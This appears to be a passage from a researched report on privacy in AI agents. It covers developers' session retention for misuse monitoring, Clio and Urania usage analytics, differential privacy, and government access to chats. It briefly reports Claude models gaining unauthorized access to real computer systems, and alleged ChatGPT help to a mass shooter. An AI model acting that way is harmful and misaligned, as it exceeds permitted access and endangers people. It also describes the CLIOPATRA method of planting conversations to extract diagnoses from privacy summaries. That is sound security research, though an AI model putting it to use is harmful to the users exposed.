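The two newer designs are similar enough that a business might choose between them based on the quality of the models, but they differ in what the developer learns. OpenAI states that it receives the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's announcement says flags go "directly to the customer", but it is unclear whether Anthropic also gets a copy, which matters if the customer ignores the flag. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero data retention, so it presumably learns enough to close an account.

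In all three designs, outsiders have to trust that the system works as the company describes unless they have some way to audit it.

### Why consumers get none of it

Our user, with her ChatGPT Plus subscription, can't use any of this. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing is for eligible enterprise and API customers, and that OpenAI's settings for its consumer plans haven't changed. Anthropic's new safeguards are also limited to organizations. Individuals therefore have the least protection from human review, and their sessions are more likely to contain their own medical bills than a company's source code.

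The reason is partly practical, since she doesn't have a cloud storage account with her own encryption keys or a security team to investigate alerts. She also lacks the bargaining power of the companies Anthropic consulted about its new design, a group that included a quarter of the Fortune 100.

Letting a consumer review her own alerts also creates a problem, because she is both the investigator and the person under suspicion. When a bank receives an alert about an employee, someone else investigates. An honest user would be glad to learn that somebody had stolen her password, but a fraudster would learn from the same alert that the developer had noticed the fraud.

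She could still have some of the protections. OpenAI could bar staff from opening consumer sessions by default, as Anthropic says it does for businesses' retained data, and give her a log showing whether anyone had opened her sessions. It could also act on automated alerts without staff reading the session, and let them open it only if she appealed and gave permission.

Appeals would matter a great deal in such a system because, in the earlier example, a developer that suspended every flagged account without a further check would be wrong about 99% of the time. Appeals are also hard to design. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

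A business that uses OpenAI's models can keep one user's suspicious activity from cutting off its other users, but only by letting OpenAI tell them apart. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization's access to some models. If the organization labels each user's requests with a unique identifier, OpenAI may instead suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

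### Whether the developer should hold the sessions

Central retention is most useful when the customer is the attacker. A bank will probably investigate an alert about one of its employees, but a shell company set up for extortion will ignore one. Without reading anything, the developer can still block requests and close the account, but it can't easily find out what the extortionist was planning or whom to warn.

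Storing sessions in one place also helps when an investigation starts outside Anthropic. If a hospital discovered that someone had used Claude to break into its network, Anthropic could search 30 days of sessions from all its customers for the hospital's name. If each customer held its own sessions, Anthropic would have to search many separate stores automatically or ask each customer to look. The newer designs might allow the automatic search, since the software can already read a rolling window of sessions, but neither company's announcement describes one.

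A third benefit is that people can correct the software. Anthropic notes that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under its new safeguards, the reviewer works for the customer, and Anthropic doesn't use the customer's data to train models or classifiers. So if Anthropic's classifier keeps flagging a drug company's toxicologists, the company can dismiss every alert, but those corrections won't improve the classifier. Anthropic does train its detection on flagged consumer conversations, so consumers help build safeguards that these businesses use without contributing to them.

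The first argument against keeping sessions centrally is that nearly all of the 10 million sessions belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and a thief, a careless employee or a government with a court order could get at them. If the developer didn't keep the sessions, it couldn't leak them. Anthropic's 30-day limit and narrow access reduce the risk, but new sessions are added every day, so there is always a month of data that could be stolen.

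Businesses also have to rely on Anthropic's word about other uses of their data. The company says its 30-day rule "was not motivated by a desire to train on enterprise data" and that it will never do so without explicit permission. There is no evidence that it has broken this promise, but a customer that holds the data and the keys relies on it much less.

It is unclear whether retention was necessary at all. Anthropic called it essential in August, but from September it let eligible customers use the same models with no retention while they waited for the new safeguards. This suggests that Anthropic could tolerate the risk for some customers. Microsoft made a similar decision when it offered businesses a lower level of telemetry than consumers.

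Anthropic has a reasonable answer to this. The exception covers only eligible organizations' internal use, and real-time classifiers still check every request. A large bank is unlikely to be running an extortion campaign, so an exception that works for the bank might not work for a new, unknown customer. But in giving this answer, Anthropic also concedes that the rule was broader than it needed to be. Its announcement mentions theft of enterprise credentials, which could happen even at a bank, but the bank has a strong reason to investigate that itself.

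CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes an analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, who saw the August dispute as a disagreement about how much raw content a developer needs beyond its alerts. In Gogia's account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer the alert. Gogia also warned that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer.

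That was a fair description in August, but Anthropic has since adopted most of OpenAI's position for customers it approves. The two companies' policies for other businesses are also more alike than the dispute suggested, because OpenAI keeps ordinary API customers' abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Customer-held storage looks clearly better for an organization with its own security staff. The case for the developer holding sessions briefly is stronger for unknown accounts, provided software does nearly all the checking and people read very few sessions.

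### What the companies have published about results

The value of retaining data depends on how many attacks it reveals that single-request checks would miss. In a September announcement, Anthropic said it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the previous few months, but it gave no detection or false alarm rate. OpenAI gave neither when it previewed Private Safety Processing.

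The operation against roughly 50 organizations is better evidence, because it shows that attackers carry work from one session to the next. Pogorelec's summary doesn't describe how Anthropic found it, so it's unclear whether the 30-day rule helped. Anthropic also reported three incidents on July 30 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These support the argument that developers need to watch what agents do, but they don't show that developers have to keep every customer's sessions for a month.

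It is also unclear why the period should be 30 days. Anthropic's September announcement says only that effective detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". Best-of-N jailbreaking could show up within an hour, but a spy could wait more than 30 days between steps.

A developer could measure how much user history its monitoring needs by hiding staged attacks in ordinary traffic, with each attack spread over several sessions. It would run its monitoring on single requests, then on a week of sessions, then on a month, and count the attacks it caught and the innocent users it flagged each time. If monitoring a week of sessions caught nearly as many attacks as monitoring a month, the developer would have little reason to keep data for longer than a week.

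## Usage statistics that hide individuals

A developer can answer some questions about its agent's users without anyone examining a particular account, such as how many people use the agent to compare health plans, or whether a new feature has attracted fraudsters. Software can read the sessions and give staff only counts and short descriptions of large groups. Unlike the monitoring of individual accounts, these summaries aren't supposed to be traceable to any one user.

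Several developers work this way. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot conversations, Microsoft's researchers analyzed files containing only classifier outputs and simple measurements such as sentence length. They reported only results that covered more than 200 users. Anthropic has published much more detail about its system, Clio, and outsiders have used that detail to build a copy and attack it.

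### From conversations to clusters

Clio takes a random sample of conversations, and a small Claude model answers a question about each one, such as what the user asked for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic calls each answer a facet, and instructs the model to leave out names, locations and other identifying details. If the user in the earlier example had taken her medical bills to Claude, the facet might be "compare three health insurance plans using past bills".

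Next, Clio converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so similar requests get similar numbers. It then sorts the conversations into clusters by these numbers, using a standard method called k-means. Her conversation would probably join other questions about insurance. Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of three people's requests might identify them.

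A larger Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining cluster. It works from a sample of the short answers instead of the conversations, and its instructions again forbid private details. Finally, a model grades each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that score below 3. An analyst might see the title "Compare health insurance plans" and the number of conversations in the cluster, but not any user's bills.

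Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Reading them at five minutes each would take people more than 8,000 hours.

### How well Clio did in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic measured how much private information survived each step in a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. After the first step, about 1.5% of the short answers still contained such information, and none of the final cluster descriptions did.

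A Claude model did this grading too, so the test would miss anything the model didn't recognize as private. Anthropic checked the grader on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% of them correctly. That is good evidence that the grader notices a name or address, but weaker evidence that it notices ordinary details that identify someone in combination.

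Clio also has to describe the conversations accurately. It correctly categorized 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics, partly because Claude was evasive when it wrote the test conversations.

Real conversations are harder to check. In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design studies with it, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. For example, if a researcher asks what attitude each user has toward running, Claude may label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running.

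Clio can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions slightly favor titles that clearly describe harmful behavior. A company that used these titles to justify more monitoring could overstate the problem.

### The version that finds misuse

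Clio has helped Anthropic catch people breaking its rules. In one case it grouped many accounts' requests for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Clio also uncovered accounts reselling access to Claude and a network using one complicated prompt for sexual role-play.

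For this work, however, Anthropic turns off some of the protections. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs don't drop small clusters or use the final privacy check, and that authorized staff can link the results to individual accounts. These staff can also read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls the safety setup "a different version of Clio". Users can therefore learn little from the privacy tests about the version that led to the bans.

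Clio can help honest users as well. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' flags with a separate rating of how worrying each cluster was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with résumés, programmers asking security-related questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. Developers can use results like these to reduce false alarms without having staff read people's résumés.

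The research version sometimes reveals misuse too. Anthropic passes the totals to its Safeguards team, which can then look for a new kind of abuse, though the totals don't show who was responsible.

### Recovering a diagnosis from a cluster

In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal someone's illness. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. For each of 100 invented patients, they added the patient's conversation to 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection, and tried to recover the patient's disease.

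Their attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows Clio's minimum cluster size and which models it uses. They can read the published descriptions, open accounts and plant conversations in the data, but they can't read other people's conversations or change Clio itself.

A language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of patients. The attack exceeded that rate with every family of models the researchers used to run Clio.

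| Models running the copy | Correct when the attacker always guessed | Patients for whom a cautious attacker answered | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The attack's headline result, nearly perfect accuracy for up to 65% of patients, comes from the Qwen models. The figure was 17% for Claude, which Anthropic's system uses. That is still serious for those patients, because the attacker could tell which answers to trust.

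Several safeguards failed. Claude's short answers still included the disease for 49 of the 100 patients and the gender for 53. The minimum cluster size didn't help much because the attacker's own conversations counted toward it, so a cluster could meet the minimum with only one real patient in it.

The final privacy check did worst, flagging none of the 163 descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had confidently extracted a disease. More than half received the top score. In its explanations, the model classed age, gender and symptoms as common information, which is true of each detail but not of the combination.

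The attack was less effective when the data included more conversations. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude version revealed the disease of 26% of patients with 1,000 other conversations in the data, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried a programming example, which is closer to what coding agents handle. They recovered a secret access key from 56 of 100 conversations. The invented users had told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it more likely to survive the first step.

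### Whether the attack would work on Anthropic

In a separate test of the real system, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify people from the published clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

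The Imperial researchers worked from the published data and didn't test planted conversations. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because the company reveals a study's dates only afterward, samples randomly, and has staff review every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance. They also point out that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of messages.

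Random sampling is Anthropic's strongest defense. If a study used one in every 1,000 conversations, a particular patient's conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being included, and an attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to create about 49,000. This makes it very hard to target a chosen person. A small company that analyzed all its conversations would not have this protection.

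The CLIOPATRA results are therefore better evidence about Clio's design than about the danger to Claude's users today. One of the three researchers, Kairouz, also helped develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio, but their criticism of the privacy check does not depend on that connection.

### Summaries that quote people

An attacker may not have to plant anything if the summaries quote users. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested what leaks to an attacker who only reads the published summaries. It put unique strings, such as fake email addresses and phone numbers, into many of 3,000 artificial conversations, then counted how often these strings appeared in the summaries.

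Mehta used summaries that quoted examples from each cluster, which Clio's instructions are meant to prevent. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had summaries that leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, but any real person whose address was among those 51 would still have been exposed.

Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and removing text that looked like private information reduced the measured leaks to zero, but also removed 41% of the clusters. The zero is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the filter searched for patterns like those of the planted strings. It might have missed an identifying description such as "the dentist in Leeds who is suing her landlord". The minimum also counted conversations instead of users, so a cluster could have consisted of 25 conversations from one person.

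Exact numbers can reveal information even when the descriptions don't. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% of which show low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the count for high frustration because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it is one conversation.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to results before anyone publishes them. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes an extra record. A method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

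Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including someone's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance, δ. The same limit applies to leaving the record out, so the record can't make much difference either way.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can affect the result. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but requires more noise. At zero, no record could affect the result, so the result would be useless. Delta (δ) allows for rare failures of epsilon's limit. It should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people, because a method that published one random person's entire record from a million would satisfy the definition with a delta of one in a million.

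Suppose a developer wants to publish how many users asked about fertility treatment last month, and the true number is 1,204. The developer counts each user once, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most one. Before publishing the total, the developer adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. With a scale of 1/ε, this method satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

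| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation (√2/ε) | about 1.4 | about 14 |
| 95% of published numbers fall within | 3 of the true count | 30 of the true count |
| Most that one user can multiply the chance of any result | 2.72 | 1.11 |

At ε = 0.1, the developer might publish 1,191 or 1,220, which is close enough for most purposes. But if only 12 people had asked, the noise would usually be about as large as the count, and the developer might publish a negative number.

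Someone who knows what every other user asked might think there is a 50% chance that our user asked about fertility treatment. At ε = 1, no published number could raise that estimate above 73%. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

Each new publication weakens the privacy guarantee. If the developer published a fresh count every week at ε = 0.1, the total ε could reach 5.2 after a year, which would allow one person's data to change the probability of a given set of published counts by a factor of about 181. A company that advertises a small ε should therefore state how many results that figure covers.

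### Protecting a conversation or a person

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. In the fertility example, a record contained all of one user's data. Many systems instead treat each conversation as a record, which hides whether a particular conversation took place but gives less protection to a user who had many.

If a user has 30 conversations and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, her overall guarantee could be as weak as ε = 30. Her conversations could then change the probability of a published result by a factor of about ten trillion, which is practically no limit. The published statistics might hide any single question about her insulin but still reveal that someone asked about insulin every day.

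Agents make this problem worse because they can spread one user's activity across many records. An agent might start a new session each morning to check a user's mail, or divide a task among several other agents. A developer might even treat each request to the model as a separate record. The insurance comparison involved 31 tool calls, and so about 32 requests. At ε = 0.1 per request, the guarantee for the whole session would weaken to ε = 3.2.

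A developer can avoid this by counting each user once or limiting how many sessions each user can add to a total. If it allowed 30 sessions per user and wanted an overall guarantee of ε = 1, it would need noise with a standard deviation of about 42 instead of 1.4. That much noise is manageable for a count in the tens of thousands but not for a rare topic.

Even protecting each user doesn't fully protect the other people they mention. If our user, her mother and her sister-in-law each asked their agents about her brother's biopsy, removing any one user's data would still leave two sessions about him.

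### What Urania loses

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses differential privacy to produce summaries like Clio's. Like Clio, it has a model summarize each conversation and converts the summary into numbers. It then finds cluster centers using a version of k-means that adds noise for privacy, and assigns each conversation to the nearest center.

Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones. A model then writes a description from those keywords alone.

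This last step is the main improvement over Clio. The model that writes the description never sees a conversation or a summary of one, so a planted instruction can't make it repeat what someone said. Urania's guarantee holds however the models behave, while Clio's protection depends on models following instructions.

Anthropic hadn't released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version of Clio and compared Urania with it. They measured how many of the simplified version's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total epsilon below is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

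| Total epsilon | Approximate number of clusters | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | Not given | 90.7% |
| 17 | 3,700 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 3,300 | 46.1% |
| 8 | Not given | 27.1% |
| 5 | 300 | 7.8% |

Most of the topics had disappeared by a total epsilon of 5, which Liu and colleagues call "high privacy," although it gives much weaker protection than the setting in the fertility example. They blame much of the loss on the private clustering method, which found fewer useful centers as the noise increased. A better method might preserve more topics.

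Urania's remaining summaries were also vaguer. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on its keyword list.

Oddly, a language model judging the summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that limiting the keywords made some summaries more focused, but warn that people might notice the lost detail better than a model does. Both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 in a separate test, so the preference may not mean much.

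Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell from the summaries that one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. The difference is small partly because the attack was weak.

In CLIOPATRA, a tougher test, the cautious attacker's answers were correct 48% of the time against a version of Urania running Claude at ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50 this rose to 65%, and with Qwen it reached 100%. Annamalai and colleagues chose these large ε values for comparison and note that they would be inadequate in practice. A developer's statement that it uses differential privacy means little without the value of ε.

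Google has since used Urania with a far smaller epsilon. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and state a total epsilon of at most 0.04. They obtained roughly 800 clusters after dropping those with fewer than 50 conversations. But Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation, so someone with 100 conversations could have a total epsilon of 4.

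*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system designed to recover some of the lost detail. It starts with the questions analysts want to answer and produces an artificial table with statistics similar to the real data's. On WildChat, answers from this table were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier method. Rare categories can still fall below the privacy threshold, so the system prompts a model to suggest categories that are probably missing. The model might correctly guess that some people ask about rare cancers, but the noise could still hide how many.

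### Why one dangerous user stays hidden

Losing rare cases is a serious problem for safety monitoring, because one user trying to build a biological weapon would be such a case. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. The research version would probably drop such a conversation or absorb it into a larger cluster about biology.

Differential privacy, by definition, limits how well anyone can detect an attacker from the published statistics. Suppose an alarm uses only those statistics and goes off on 0.1% of days when no attacker is present. If one attacker adds a single record, then at ε = 1 and with a negligible delta, the alarm can go off on at most 0.27% of days when he is present, no matter how it analyzes the statistics.

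The developer would need an epsilon of at least 6.9 to catch him 95% of the time with the same rate of false alarms. But that would weaken the guarantee for every honest user too, since the method has to treat their records the same way.

Large groups are easier to find. If 500 accounts started asking for the same kind of spam, the count would rise by 500, far more than the typical noise of 14 at ε = 0.1. A developer can therefore use the statistics to detect a spam network, a sudden increase in fraud or a classifier that keeps flagging résumés. To act on any of these, the developer would still have to look at individual accounts.

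That is possible because the original sessions usually still exist. Liu and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the published summaries and doesn't address the risks of collecting conversations in one place.

### Marketing with the same statistics

A developer can still use statistics commercially when they hide individuals. Two of the five categories in the Gemini study were brand marketing and e-commerce, and one of the researchers works in Google Marketing. The study could help Google decide which features to build or which businesses to approach, even if nobody looks at a user's images.

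Anthropic is open about using Clio for safety and product improvement. Willison quoted Anthropic staff saying they studied the topics users raised, then hired people to create new training data on those topics. They also generated artificial data to avoid training on the conversations themselves. This is much better for privacy than training on real sessions, but users' activity still helps Anthropic build a product it can sell.

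Group statistics can also affect people who never contributed to them. If an insurer learned that a third of people comparing plans had asked about fertility treatment, it could raise the price of plans that cover the treatment. Our user would pay more whether or not her session was in the data. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the insurer would learn the same thing without her data.

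A company that promised to use statistics only for safety would need rules about who may request an analysis and what they may do with the results. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that runs the analysis inside secure hardware and is designed to release only anonymous totals. Such a system could reassure our user that nobody at the company had read her bills, but the company could still give the totals to its marketing department.

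## Government access and political surveillance

A detective who wants to know what one person asked an agent needs the session itself, because statistics that hide individuals are of little use. A court can compel the developer to hand the session over, the developer can give it to the police without being asked, or the agent can report its user directly. Monitoring can also become political without any new disclosure if someone changes what it searches for. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others. For example, a strict warrant requirement doesn't stop a developer from voluntarily giving the police a session.

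### Warrants, subpoenas and gag orders

The main US law on records held by online services is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Investigators can get basic account data, such as a name or payment details, with a subpoena, which often doesn't involve a judge. For content they generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Congress wrote the act with email in mind, and how it applies to agents isn't fully settled, but developers follow similar rules. OpenAI, for example, accepts a subpoena for account data and requires a warrant or its equivalent for content.

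Investigators who subpoenaed OpenAI about the user comparing health plans would learn that she has a Plus subscription and how she pays for it. With a warrant, they could get her medical bills and the email about her brother's biopsy. They could already seek these from Google or her doctor, but the agent's session puts them in one place with a written summary. The health privacy law that binds her doctor generally wouldn't cover OpenAI's copy.

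Account data can be politically sensitive too. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent Meta subpoenas asking who ran accounts that posted about immigration raids in Pennsylvania. The department withdrew the subpoenas in January 2026 after the accounts' owner went to court, which was possible only because Meta had warned the owner.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise such a warning unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. But prosecutors can ask a court for a gag order if notice might endanger someone, lead a suspect to destroy evidence or otherwise harm the investigation. The developer can still object to the demand, but the user can't, because she doesn't know about it. OpenAI tells her once the order expires.

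Police sometimes have the text of a prompt and ask an AI company to identify who wrote it. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security investigators in Maine had prompts that a suspect had shared with an undercover agent, and they asked OpenAI for records on whoever had entered them. Those prompts were distinctive enough that they probably identified one person. A demand for everyone who asked how to organize a protest would be far more dangerous. OpenAI's current policy requires agencies to identify the account "unambiguously" and give a time period. That gives OpenAI a good reason to refuse such a demand, though a court could overrule the refusal.

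Investigators can sometimes get a user's AI records without going to the developer. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal agents seized a fraud defendant's devices and found documents he had made with Claude. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the documents, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose users' data to the authorities.

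### How often governments ask

The companies' transparency reports, including OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, give the number of these demands. Numbers in parentheses show how many of them resulted in the company disclosing data, where it has published that figure.

| Company and period | Account data | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
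| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half. They are still rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI disclosed content from only 84 accounts in the second half of 2025. It disclosed data in one of ten emergency requests in the same period, so calling a request an emergency evidently isn't enough to obtain data. However, OpenAI may have had no matching data for some of those requests.

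The table leaves out national security demands. The government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain content, and national security letters to obtain limited information about someone's identity. Companies can report the number of these demands only as a range. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0–99 for all of 2024, so a reader can't tell whether either company received any.

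Companies send the authorities far more information without being asked than in response to demands. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 870 for every request for content it received. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it.

### The order to keep deleted chats

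In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, even if they had deleted their chats. One user tried to intervene, calling the order mass surveillance. Wang replied that requiring a private company to keep its records for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance.

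She was right about the order's purpose, but for about four months OpenAI held chats that its users thought had been deleted, and a prosecutor with a warrant might have been able to get them. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

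The order did not cover API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their output. A company served with a warrant for stored records can hand over only what it has. If OpenAI deletes the insurance chat on day 30 and a warrant arrives on day 40, it cannot hand over the chat. When a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging app Signal in 2016, Signal could produce little more than the date an account was created and the date it last connected.

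Investigators can get around deletion if they act early. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can require a company to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. A court can also authorize a wiretap on future communications. Neither method recovers a session that the developer has already erased, so deletion protects people best when the government becomes interested in them only afterward. If a user lets Anthropic train on her coding sessions today, a prosecutor might ask for them in 2031.

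### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over concerning behavior but had not told the police, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

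O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Software had flagged the account, and staff considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some employees had disagreed and urged the company to alert the police.

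The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found her second account only after her name became public. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relays allegations from Mother Jones that ChatGPT joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack and helped her troubleshoot her gun's magazine. If that is accurate, OpenAI not only failed to make a phone call but also lost track of a user it already considered dangerous, while its model was helping her.

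O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" and no longer required a user to have discussed a target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under the new criteria. If OpenAI made the change before the attack, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. Solomon said OpenAI had agreed to review old cases, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this.

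Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Days later, the company published its current rule in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags conversations, trained reviewers read them in context, and OpenAI investigates a small share further, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases. It notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI kept the words "imminent" and "credible" from its old standard but now requires less evidence.

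Anthropic doesn't normally disclose data to governments without valid legal process, but makes an exception when it believes disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death. US law allows but doesn't require both companies to make such emergency disclosures.

### When a developer should call the police

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". Whether a call would have been enough depends on how officers would have responded. They had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A report about ChatGPT might have changed how they saw the household, or they might have filed it without acting.

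Giansante argues that developers shouldn't set their own thresholds for reporting users. Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients, but a developer faces no penalty for wrongly deciding not to report a threatening user. A missed attack also does much more harm than an unnecessary police visit.

The bank comparison also supports the case against developers reporting users to the authorities. US financial institutions, including banks, casinos and money transfer firms, file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because they face penalties for missing a case and none for filing too many. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement about roughly 4% of its reports. These reports describe transfers of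 money, whereas a developer's would describe what people wrote when they were angry, frightened by their own thoughts or working on a thriller. People who expect a visit from the police may stop asking for help.

A ban also could not trigger a report automatically. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, which would mean about 63,000 reports a day, and most of these bans presumably had nothing to do with violence. Anthropic also reversed 42,000 of them after appeals, about 11% of the appeals it received. Restoring an account would not undo the harm if a mistaken report had already sent armed officers to the wrong house.

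Canada's proposed response, Bill C-34, is milder than the debate about it suggests. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Its operator would have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", it uses for notifying the police, and how many times it has notified them. As introduced, these provisions don't require the operator to notify the police. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that committee hearings would start in the week of November 16.

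Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, opposes the bill in a 2026 article for the Epoch Times. He suggests that the "crisis service" could be the police, which seems far-fetched because the chatbot refers the user to the service without sending her conversation anywhere. His better argument is about incentives. Vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue may lead a company to report doubtful cases to protect itself, and the police would then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

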